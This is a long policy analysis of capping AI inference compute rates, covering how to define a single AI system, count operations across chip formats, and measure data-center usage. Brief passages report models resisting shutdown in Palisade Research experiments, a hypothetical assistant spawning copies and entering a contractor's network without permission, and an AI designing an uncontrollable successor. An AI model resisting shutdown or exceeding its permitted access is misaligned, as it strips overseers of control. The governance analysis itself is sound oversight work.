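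The data leave out unpublished failed experiments, so the research used more computation than Barnett could count. Hardware speeds are also missing for 13 of the 36 innovations. But Barnett points out that researchers under a cap could use their computation more efficiently or run their hardware for longer. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the computation per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even if the trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's total limit, and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, a hundredth of his rate cap.

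### The time a rate cap buys

A rate cap can give people more time to notice and stop a dangerous project. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives an example from training. Sixteen H100s, the smallest cluster its proposed treaty would monitor, would need 730 days to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters this small but thinks they might detect a run that lasted two years.

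The same reasoning applies to inference. Suppose an AI system needs 10^26 FLOP to design a successor that its developers could not control. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could do this in about 16 hours at their peak rate. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same work would take 11.6 days. Staff would have more than a week to examine the system's work and shut the system down, instead of finding the finished design the next morning.

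The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the computation. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes starting with quarterly reports of computation. In the three months between reports, a system at the cap could perform 7.9×10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as in this example. Daily reports would reveal the run before a tenth of the work was done. The company could also avoid the delay by dividing the work among 17 systems, if the regulator applied the cap to each one separately.

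## What counts as a single AI system

The law's definition of a system determines whether 17 systems working on one design would each have their own limit or share one. Aguirre gives a formal definition of the inference rate and a simpler approximation, and for a popular chatbot these can differ by a factor of millions.

### Aguirre's definitions

The formal definition in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human starts from an output's compute causal graph. This graph contains every computation that could have changed the output, including training, going back to the last significant change by a person.

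Output compute is the number of operations in the graph. The inference compute rate is the speed at which this number grows over a series of outputs:

inference compute rate = (output compute now − output compute at the previous output) ÷ time between the two outputs

Training appears in both totals, so it cancels out. One copy of the 100-billion-parameter model generating 50 tokens per second uses 10^13 FLOP/s.

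Aguirre's approximation, which uses the speed of the whole cluster, is correct if the whole cluster works on one connected series of outputs. But a chatbot's cluster works on millions of unconnected series at once. If a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s serves 10 million people simultaneously, each conversation uses 10^13 FLOP/s. The chatbot is then exactly at the cap under the approximation, but 10 million times below it under the formal definition.

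Aguirre's other wording does not settle which answer he wants. The policy chapter of Keep the Future Human proposes a cap on "the compute rate of AI model outputs", which fits the formal definition. But the chapter also refers to a limit on a whole AI system, and Aguirre converts the reporting threshold into a number of chips, which suggests that he pictures a large system as filling a cluster.

The choice of definition determines whether the cap affects ordinary AI services. Denain and colleagues estimated that all of OpenAI's inference in 2025 ran at 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s. That was already over the limit if the whole service counted as one system, but if each conversation counted separately, OpenAI could have grown a millionfold without reaching it. The formal definition fits Aguirre's purpose better, since millions of people using AI for everyday tasks do not amount to a runaway superintelligence.

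#### Gaps in the formal definition

In the formal definition, Aguirre does not say how large an output is, and the computation rate depends on it. Suppose a user sends a message every two minutes and the model takes ten seconds to write each 500-token reply. If each token counts as an output, the rate is 10^13 FLOP/s while the model is writing. If each reply counts as an output, the same computation is averaged over two minutes, and the rate is about 8×10^11 FLOP/s, a twelfth as much.

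Larger outputs also allow bursts above the cap. A system could run at ten times the cap for an hour, then sit idle for nine hours before releasing its answer, and its average rate between outputs would equal the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. A regulator could prevent this by treating every intermediate result as an output, or by measuring the rate over a fixed period such as a second or a minute.

The phrase "could potentially change" also covers more than Aguirre probably intends. Chips process many conversations in one batch, and a change in the batch can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change a word in a reply. A literal reading of the definition would therefore join all 280 conversations in the earlier B200 example into one system, although none of the users learns anything from the others. A usable rule would have to ignore such accidental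 influences and count only computations that pass on information.

### Six possible units

The causal graph is one of at least six units to which a law could apply the cap.

| Unit | Who could measure it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The company serving the model | A single very fast session | Any number of copies working together |
| Model | The developer, if nobody else runs the model | All use of one model, including large teams of copies | Teams that combine several models |
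| Cluster | The data center's owner, or an inspector | Large concentrations of chips | Work spread over several sites |
| Operator | The operator, or its cloud provider | Everything one company runs | Work shared among companies |
| Task | The software that assigns the work | Teams of agents, whatever models and machines they use | A large job that the operator declares as several small ones |
| Causal graph | An operator with complete records of what each agent read and wrote | Everything that contributed to a result | Copies that do similar work without exchanging information |

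A single copy of a model is the narrowest unit a cap could apply to. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on each copy would have no practical effect, because every copy runs far below that rate. Caps on the model, the cluster or the operator are too broad, because they add up work that shares only its software, location or owner.

A task limit is practical where one program assigns all the work. In the experiments of *The Organization of Inference* (2026), for example, all stages of a job share a budget of 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. The budget counts each piece of text once, even if the model reads it again at a later stage. A regulator would also have to count the rereading, which can account for most of an agent's computation. Defining a task is harder, because the operator writes the description, and "Improve our next model" could be one task or ten thousand.

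The causal graph avoids that problem because it follows the flow of information, regardless of how the operator labels the work. But it can miss a large effort whose parts don't exchange information. If someone used 10 million copies of a model to attack 10 million different companies, and no copy read another's results, each copy would count as a separate small system. Only a limit on the model or the operator would count their computation together.

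#### Counting agents by their goals

Legal scholars face a similar problem when they ask which AI is responsible for a harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model, direct a group of small open-source agents and exchange data with an outside mapping service. Months later, investigators find that some AI in this group used a defense contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many AI actors took part.

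Hardware is little help in counting AI systems, because a single conversation can move among chips in several data centers on different continents. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects each AI action to a responsible person, much as banks must know who is behind a transaction. Thick identification sorts the AIs themselves into agents with stable, coherent goals. They argue that the law needs thick identification to deter AIs, because a penalty does not deter the wrongdoer if it falls on an agent with separate interests.

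Arbel and colleagues compare AIs to identical twins whom nobody can tell apart. If each twin cares only about herself, the law must punish the one who broke it. If both are satisfied whenever either succeeds, the law must treat them as one. It is unclear which case copies of a model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. The effect was small, but Arbel and colleagues take it as a sign that some models care about their copies as well as themselves.

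A rate cap probably does not need thick identification. A regulator can add up operations without knowing anyone's goals, and has no reliable way to read goals from a model's internal workings. The cap does need thin identification, because someone has to answer for each system's total.

Arbel and colleagues' solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold its own property, including computing power, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. They propose it for liability, but a regulator could also cap the computation of each A-corp. Since one person could set up hundreds of them, the regulator would have to add together the computation of all those with the same owner. The proposal would make that easier by requiring public records of ownership.

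### Units in existing legal texts

#### The US executive order

The US executive order of 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), used the cluster as its unit. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster had to report it if it met three conditions:

- the machines were in a single data center;
- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through one another;
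- their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

The number is the same as in Aguirre's cap, but applying the order didn't require a definition of an AI system. A cluster's owner could check all three conditions by looking at the equipment, without knowing what the machines were doing. As a result, a company with two data centers, each holding 60,000 H100s, had nothing to report, even if both worked on the same project. A cluster above the threshold had to be reported even if it served a thousand unrelated customers. Neither result matters much for a reporting rule, but under a cap the first would be a loophole and the second would stop harmless work.

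#### The draft international agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a much broader definition. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than sixteen H100s, if the chips are in the same place, are connected by links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work together, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, explains that the memory limit was added later to cover networks of many small sites.

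The draft gives practical reasons for these thresholds. Ordinary internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits per second, and very few individuals own sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Lower thresholds would also be harder to enforce. The drafters expect that inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

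This definition is meant for locating chips so that inspectors can watch them. It would be too broad as the unit for a rate cap, because every customer of a shared data center would belong to the same system. The third condition, that chips are networked to work together, is more useful because it applies at any distance and connection speed.

Connection speed is a poor test of whether a team of agents counts as a single system. The draft notes that, with current methods, training needs far more bandwidth than inference. Agents that cooperate by exchanging text need very little. If a token takes up four or five bytes, 10,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second each produce about 20 megabits per second, which many home connections can carry. Even at the cap, where the 100-billion-parameter model could write 5×10^8 tokens per second, the text would take less than 25 gigabits per second.

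#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is the trained product, which can perform a wide range of tasks and form part of many applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

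Neither definition depends on how many copies are running. A chatbot is one system whether it has ten users or a hundred million. If a company offers the same model as a chatbot, a coding tool and a research assistant, it has one model but arguably three systems. A rate cap on each system in the European sense would therefore allow three times as much computation as the same cap on the model, and a fourth product would raise the total again.

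Developers could evade a per-model cap in a similar way, by retraining a model slightly and calling it new. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate model only if the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) used more than 3×10^25 operations, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Below that, it would have been a derivative of the original. A rate cap could require derivatives to share the original's limit. But a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 3×10^25 operations in three and a half days, so a large company could still create a new model, and get a new allowance, fairly quickly.

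The European definitions also leave open how to treat systems that a company uses only internally, which is where runaway AI research would most likely happen. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act covers internal systems with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this means for inference.

### Four cases

The six units give very different results for the same activity. The table below applies them to four cases, using achieved rates and ignoring long contexts.

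In the first case, a company runs its chatbot for 10 million simultaneous users from five data centers. In the second, a project modeled on the Navier–Stokes run has 10,000 agents, each using a trillion parameters. In the third, two firms each run 600,000 such agents, and the two groups exchange messages. In the fourth, a million people each download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and run one copy at home.

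| Unit | Public chatbot | 10,000 agents on one project | Agents of two firms | Open-weight model on scattered machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Model | 10^20 | 10^18, plus all other use of the model | 6×10^19 each, or 1.2×10^20 if they share a model | 10^19 |
| Cluster | 2×10^19 at each site | 10^18, if the cluster does nothing else | 6×10^19 each, if they use separate clusters | 10^13 |
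| Operator | 10^20 | 10^18, plus everything else the company runs | 6×10^19 each | 10^13 |
| Task | 10^13 | 10^18 | 1.2×10^20 if they share a task | 10^13, or 10^19 if the machines cooperate |
| Causal graph | 10^13 | Up to 10^18 | Up to 1.2×10^20 | 10^13, or 10^19 if the machines cooperate |

For the chatbot, defining the system by its task or causal graph gives the sensible answer, and using the operator's total is misleading. A regulator could still start with that total, which is easier to measure, and let the company show that its conversations are separate, for instance by proving that no user's session can read another's and that no agent passes results between accounts. This would follow Aguirre's principle of assuming a connection unless there is clear reason to rule one out. It would also affect product design, because a shared memory that let the chatbot use what it learned from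 one user to help another would join the conversations and put the company at its limit.

Aguirre's approximation fits the project with 10,000 agents because the agents build on each other's results, so the cluster's speed is close to the rate of the whole effort. The rate calculated from the causal graph might be lower if some agents worked on approaches that nobody used. But a failed attempt influences any agent that reads it and decides to try something else, so most failures would still count.

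#### Agents of two firms

Suppose two firms' AI systems are each within the cap but together exceed it. Treating them as one system seems right if their agents are jointly designing a new model, but absurd if one firm's agents are only buying office supplies from the other's. The causal graph does not distinguish these cases, because the computation behind a price quotation could change what the buyer does next. As more companies let agents trade and negotiate, a large part of the economy could count as one system. A rule would need to set a minimum level of cooperation, which would be about as hard to define as a "significant" human change.

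The direction of communication also matters. If the first firm's agents send results to the second firm's agents but never receive any, only the second firm's outputs depend on both firms' agents, so only the second firm would break the cap.

Neither firm can see how much computation the other uses. Aguirre's plan to label every output with a certified total and rate of computation could help, since the receiving firm could read the figures on each message. But if both firms used the same model, adding their totals would count the model's training twice, so the label would have to list the main components behind each figure.

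Another question is who is responsible for the combined system. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, use a definition of "AI agent" broad enough to include both an agent's copies and several agents acting together. They point out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified person or company. A regulator enforcing a rate cap could use such a registry to find out whom to contact about each half of a joint project, but the law would still have to set out how two firms share one limit.

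#### Open-weight models

If the million home users work independently, only counting by model gives a large number, and nobody could enforce a limit on it because the developer does not know who is running the model and no user controls what the others do. If the users' machines cooperate on one job, counting by task and counting by causal graph both give 10^19 FLOP/s. The executive order's rule would not have covered this network because the machines are in different places, but the draft treaty would cover it under its third condition.

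Scattered machines are a smaller problem for Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s than for MIRI's much stricter limits. Reaching that cap with groups of sixteen H100s, just small enough to escape the draft treaty's monitoring, would take more than 6,000 sites, and an operation of that size would be hard to keep secret.

### Dividing work to stay under the cap

Whatever unit the cap applies to, an operator can try to stay under the cap by dividing its work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to "structuring" in finance, where criminals break a large payment into small ones so that their bank does not report it. Anti-structuring rules add up related transactions, and a rate cap would need similar rules for related computation.

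The draft treaty has a general clause of this kind, which bars countries from splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips so that a covered cluster no longer counts as covered. Chips outside monitored sites must not be linked to form such a cluster or moved around to defeat monitoring. Part of this clause depends on intent, so inspectors would need evidence of why someone moved the chips. For a rate cap, it would be simpler to add up the computation rates of all systems that work toward a common result, regardless of why they were separated.

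#### Accounts

Splitting work among accounts is easiest to detect when all the accounts are at one cloud provider. The provider knows how many chips each customer rents, and therefore the maximum size of any single job the customer runs. It can also tell from the traffic between machines which ones are working together, even though it normally cannot look at customers' code or data.

A limit on rate has an advantage here over a limit on total computation. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that a provider cannot easily tell in advance which customer will exceed a total, because usage builds up over time. A rate depends on how many chips a customer is using now. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, 100,000 of them cost $6 million a day, which few customers spend. If the same chips were split among a thousand accounts,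 each paying $6,000 a day, they would attract less attention, so the provider has to know who is behind the accounts.

Checks by the cloud provider do not cover people who rent agents from an AI company. The cloud provider sees one customer, the AI company, and only the AI company can tell whether a thousand of its accounts belong to the same project. A rule would have to require both companies to identify their customers.

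#### Firms

Banks already have to identify a company's "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately controls it. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests similar checks on customers who want very large amounts of computing power, including intelligence reports in some cases. There are few enough of these customers to make the checks affordable. A regulator that knew the owners could count companies under common control as one operator.

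The 2023 executive order took a step in this direction. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers' identities and record their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. American providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models. The plan did not cover American customers or require reports on inference.

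Work divided among several cloud providers is harder to see, because each provider knows only its own part. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers share information in a way that protects customers' privacy. It also warns that when the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, both would gain from underreporting. Much of the industry is arranged this way, so a regulator could not rely on providers' records without outside checks and protection for whistleblowers.

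Common ownership does not cover independent companies that choose to cooperate. The regulator would have to examine their work through contracts, shared files or the messages their agents exchange. In these cases, a rule based on operators needs to be combined with one based on tasks or causal graphs.

#### Countries

An operator could also run part of a system in a country that has no cap. Countries that do have caps would need to share customer data to add up the computation of a system's parts, and European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips.

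The draft treaty requires this, with a presumption against selling AI chips to non-member countries. Customers in those countries could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor the work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that such an agreement can succeed without every country joining, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That seems plausible for a system at Aguirre's cap, which needs about 100,000 H100s. It would become less plausible if other countries built up their own chip production, or if better chips and models let a much smaller cluster do the same work.

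## Counting operations across number formats and chip types

To enforce a rate cap, a regulator has to decide what counts as one operation as well as what counts as one system. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 60 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and nearly 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, but its appendixes give the inference rate in "FLOP/s or other units" and specify no number format. Depending on the format, the cap could allow anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips.

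### Why one chip has several ratings

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. NVIDIA's 4-bit format can represent zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, which lets the format represent larger and smaller values.

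Shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits, and a chip can fetch more of them from memory in the same time. NVIDIA reports that each processing block of the H100 multiplies matrices twice as fast as a block of the older A100 in the same format, and that switching the H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the block's speed again, to four times that of an A100 block using 16-bit numbers.

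Shorter number formats also add rounding errors. Language models tolerate these well, and developers usually keep the most sensitive steps in a longer format. A model may therefore perform 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit operations to generate a single token.

Sparsity ratings raise the numbers further. If two of every four neighboring parameters are zero, the chip can skip those multiplications and finish in half the time. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications in its sparsity ratings, which are typically double the ordinary, "dense" ones. But developers have to prepare a model to have this pattern of zeros, and most large language models lack it.

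The table gives NVIDIA's ratings in trillions of operations per second. SemiAnalysis lists the same dense 4-bit figures for the B200 and the GB300.

| Format | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit | 1,980 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit | not available | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,960 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit with sparsity | not available | 18,000 | 20,000 |

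The GB300 is 67% faster than the B200 on 4-bit numbers but only 11% faster on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A regulator who looked only at 16-bit ratings would miss most of the 4-bit improvement.

Product pages can also mislead. NVIDIA advertises a petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s) for the H100 in TF32, a format for 32-bit work, but the chip reaches this rate only with sparsity.

Some models run on integers instead of floating-point numbers. A cap on floating-point operations, read literally, would not cover most of their arithmetic. The 2023 US executive order avoided this gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

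### Checking Aguirre's conversion

In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre converts 10^18 FLOP/s into 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, which implies that one B200 is as fast as ten H100s. In any format that both chips support, the B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H100.

Comparing the H100's 16-bit rating, 990 trillion, with the B200's dense 4-bit rating, 9,000 trillion, gives the tenfold ratio. The B200's 8-bit rating with sparsity is also 9,000 trillion, so Aguirre could have used either. He may instead have been thinking of the B200's greater output on real inference work, but the cap is in FLOP/s, which does not measure output. Mixed formats are the more likely explanation because they reproduce his numbers almost exactly.

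He estimates that either cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in several months. That is right for the H100s, which would need about 117 days at their full 16-bit rate. The 100 B200s would need about 260 days in 8-bit and 17 months in 16-bit.

If the cap applies to peak rate, the number of chips it allows also depends on which rating the regulator uses.

| Rating used | H100s at 10^20 FLOP/s | B200s | GB300s |
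|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 51,000 | 22,000 | 20,000 |
| Fastest dense format | 51,000 | 11,000 | 6,700 |
| Fastest format with sparsity | 25,000 | 5,600 | 5,000 |

At Aguirre's price of about $50,000 per B200, the largest system the cap allows would cost $2.2 billion if chips are rated at their 16-bit speed and $280 million if they are rated at the speed of their fastest format. Switching from the first rating to the second would reduce the number of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents that GB300s could run under the cap from 2.3 million to about 290,000.

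Aguirre writes that regulators can audit computation "with relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed". He wants a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write those rules first, followed by international standards organizations. That division of labor is reasonable, but the choice of number format alone can change the limit eightfold, so a legislature that left this choice to a technical committee would also be letting the committee decide much of the policy.

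### Weighting operations by format

Under a cap on achieved rate, the regulator counts the operations a system performs, so it has to decide whether a 4-bit multiplication should count as much as a 16-bit one.

A 2023 proposal for international limits on AI computation defined a "standard FLOP" for counting operations across number formats. An 8-bit multiplication counts as 1, a 4-bit one as 0.7, a 16-bit one as 1.2, a 32-bit one as 1.3 and a 64-bit one as 1.33. These weights are negotiable, and the proposal suggests setting them by experiment, for example by training models that differ only in number format and comparing how well they predict text.

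US export controls on AI chips use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which Epoch AI defines as a chip's peak operations per second, here counted in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 peaks at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000, equal to about 2.3 H100s. Its score is the same in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats because its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. The GB300 scores 40,000 in 16-bit and 8-bit but 60,000 in 4-bit. The export rule uses a chip's highest score across formats and ignores sparsity.

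| Weighting rule, using each chip's highest dense score | B200 in H100s | GB300 in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Standard FLOP | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| TPP | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Each rule would give operators a different incentive. Suppose a company under a cap on achieved rate switches a model from 16-bit to 4-bit operations. Without weighting, the company gains nothing under the cap, since the model performs the same number of operations per token. With standard FLOP weights, it can produce 1.7 times as many tokens. If each operation counts in proportion to its bits, as in TPP, it can produce four times as many. That rule would give companies a strong incentive to move to 4-bit formats and then to still shorter ones.

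Weights close to 1 make more sense for achieved operations. A model that writes nearly the same text in 4-bit as in 16-bit is nearly as capable, so discounting its 4-bit operations fourfold would greatly understate its capability. TPP is better suited to a cap on peak rate, because most chips' scores don't depend on which format their owner uses. An unweighted peak cap based on the fastest format would give operators a reason to buy chips without 4-bit circuits.

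Standard FLOP weights would be harder to maintain. The list stops at 4 bits, so regulators would need a new weight for every shorter format, and a developer who trained a model specially for one of those formats could make its weight obsolete. Regulators also cannot tell which number format a model's operations use from how a company stores the model. Software that uses NF4, the proposal's 4-bit example, typically stores parameters in that format to save memory but converts them to 16-bit numbers before multiplying.

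### Export limits since the 1990s

Governments have used limits in operations per second for decades to decide which computers companies may export. In the early 1990s, the United States and its allies measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating of a single processor was:

MTOPS = R × (1/3 + W/96)

Here R is the processor's rate in millions of operations per second and W is the length of its numbers in bits. A 64-bit operation counted as one operation, a 32-bit operation as two thirds of one, and a 16-bit operation as half. If the formula were extended to 4-bit numbers, each operation would count as 0.375, so an operator who switched from 16-bit to 4-bit could perform only a third more operations under the same cap. For a machine whose processors shared memory, officials counted the first processor's rating in full and added 75% of the rating of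 each additional processor.

Ordinary business computers soon reached the limits, and the US government kept raising them. In 1996, exporters needed a license to ship computers rated above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. That threshold rose to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years.

In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, judged the system ineffective because buyers could link computers below the limit into a cluster as powerful as a machine above it. The auditors also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of computer performance. The government tripled the limit the following month.

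In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops:

APP = the sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, a design common in scientific supercomputers, and 0.3 for other types. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and it had risen to 29 by 2018. At the lower weight, a single H100 has a weighted performance of 18 teraflops, 24 times the original limit for a whole computer.

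APP counts only 64-bit operations, which AI models hardly use, so it is nearly useless for comparing AI chips. The GB300 performs little more than a trillion 64-bit operations per second because NVIDIA used the space on the chip for circuits that handle shorter formats, and its APP is therefore far lower than the H100's.

The rules of October 2022 therefore introduced the calculation behind TPP, with a threshold of 4,800. At first they covered only chips that also had very fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. A year later the government dropped the link condition and added a limit on TPP per square millimeter of chip, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the threshold by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

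NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, half the threshold. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, although the chip offers only about a third as much TPP per dollar as the H100. Chinese companies had few alternatives, so the sales do not prove that the chip was good value. But the H20 was much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

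### Memory and tokens per operation

The H20 performs 15% as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but it moves 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35. If a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 50 gigabytes, an H20 can fetch all the parameters 80 times per second and an H100 67 times. For a single user, the H20 can therefore be faster. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 and other chips with comparable memory or link bandwidth.

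The amount of memory also affects output, since a chip needs room for each conversation's cache as well as the model. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* describes a test in late 2024 by dstack, a company that makes software for managing AI chips. A server with AMD's MI300X chips ran Llama 3.1 405B at about 1,970 tokens per second, about three times the 643 of an H100 server, although the MI300X has only about a third more peak FLOP/s than the H100. In 16-bit, the model needs about 1,053 gigabytes, and eight H100s have only 640. Even after compressing the model, dstack had almost no memory left on the H100s for batching.

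NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. Any rule based only on peak operations treats the two chips as identical.

Cheap storage outside the chip can also raise the chip's output. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips, serving 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours. Adding shared flash storage for the sessions' saved context raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7. Without it, 60% of the computation for reading input repeated earlier work. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an interest in a large gain, but avoiding repeated computation is a straightforward reason for one. The storage would not count toward a cap on peak rate, and a cap on achieved rate would give AI companies an incentive to use it.

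Peak FLOP/s can overstate how much inference specialized chips can do. Groq's early chips had very fast memory but only 230 megabytes each, so the company used 576 of them to run Llama 2 70B. Together they had a peak of about 10^17 FLOP/s, equal to that of about 110 H100s. Eight H100s could run the same model, though more slowly. A cap on peak rate would therefore count the Groq system as about 14 times as large as the eight H100s.

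### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that tries to measure these differences directly. Stewart explains that inference can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests. According to *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Erdil's model of inference speed is similar in this respect.

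Epoch models how much of a fixed workload, in this case long tasks by AI agents, each chip can handle. The result depends on three linked quantities: the number of requests per chip, the speed of each request and the total tokens per second per chip. Epoch then expresses each chip's capacity as a fraction or multiple of a GB300's.

By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. How the chips are connected explains part of the difference. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although the two chips use the same generation of silicon and their dense 4-bit ratings differ by only 11%.

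Under a rate cap, newer hardware can run many more agents at the same FLOP/s. If the cap counts each chip at its peak 16-bit rate, it allows 101,000 H100s or 40,000 GB300s. Epoch estimates that the GB300s could do about ten times as much agent work as the H100s.

A separate benchmark shows an even larger gap. On Artificial Analysis' test, where a GB300 served 57.5 agents, Wccftech reports only 1.4 per H200. Under the same cap, 101,000 H200s would serve about 140,000 agents, a sixteenth as many as the GB300s. The test may exaggerate the gap because it requires a minimum speed for every agent, and a chip that can barely reach that speed with one agent has almost no capacity left for a second. The results also come from NVIDIA, which had an incentive to tune its newest chip well.

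A regulator could set the cap in GB300-equivalents instead of FLOP/s. Epoch estimates that the 101,000 H100s the cap allows equal about 4,000 GB300s. A limit of 4,000 GB300-equivalents would allow roughly the same amount of agent work on either chip. It would also cover chips like the H20 more accurately than TPP does.

Such a rating holds only for a particular workload. In a November MLCommons test described by Nexithon Technologies, a system with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips generated about 48,900 tokens per second while serving 1,536 requests, but only about 800 while serving five. Each user got 32 tokens per second at the heavier load and 161 at the lighter one. An index has to be calculated for an assumed model, set of serving software, and load between these extremes. A company with unusual software could choose chips that scored low on the index but ran its own models well. Operators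 could also dispute a modeled estimate more easily than a figure on a data sheet.

The index would be most useful for deciding which hardware to inspect and for checking whether a limit in FLOP/s still has its intended effect. A count of operations is a better basis for a legal limit because an inspector can apply it without choosing a workload. But the law would have to specify the number formats, how to treat sparsity, and whether integer operations count.

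### Analog and optical chips

Some experimental chips do not perform separate digital operations. An analog chip can store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. When the chip applies voltages to a grid of these components, the current through each one equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet, so the grid multiplies and adds thousands of numbers in one physical step. Optical chips do similar arithmetic by changing the brightness or timing of light waves and combining them.

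Analog computation involves no floating-point operations, so a FLOP/s cap, read literally, might not apply to it. A regulator could instead count the digital multiplications and additions that would give the same result, but would have to decide how precise the analog result is, since electrical noise makes it inexact. The original US chip rule of October 2022 treated every analog operation as if it had 8 bits.

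This gap has had little practical effect so far. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists analog and optical designs as in development, while the chips in wide use are all digital: NVIDIA's and AMD's graphics processors, Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, and Cerebras's and Groq's chips.

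## Measuring the inference rate at a data center

Once the law defines an operation, a regulator can either count a data center's chips and multiply by their rated speeds, which gives the peak rate, or measure the work the chips do, which gives the achieved rate. Counting chips is much simpler, but for AI inference the peak rate is typically two to twelve times the achieved rate.

### Utilization when reading and writing

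A model uses a chip's arithmetic units more fully when it reads a prompt than when it writes, because during reading it processes many tokens each time it fetches its parameters. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which describes a simulator for planning AI data centers, uses typical utilization values from published benchmarks. The L40S in the table is a cheaper NVIDIA chip with slower memory.

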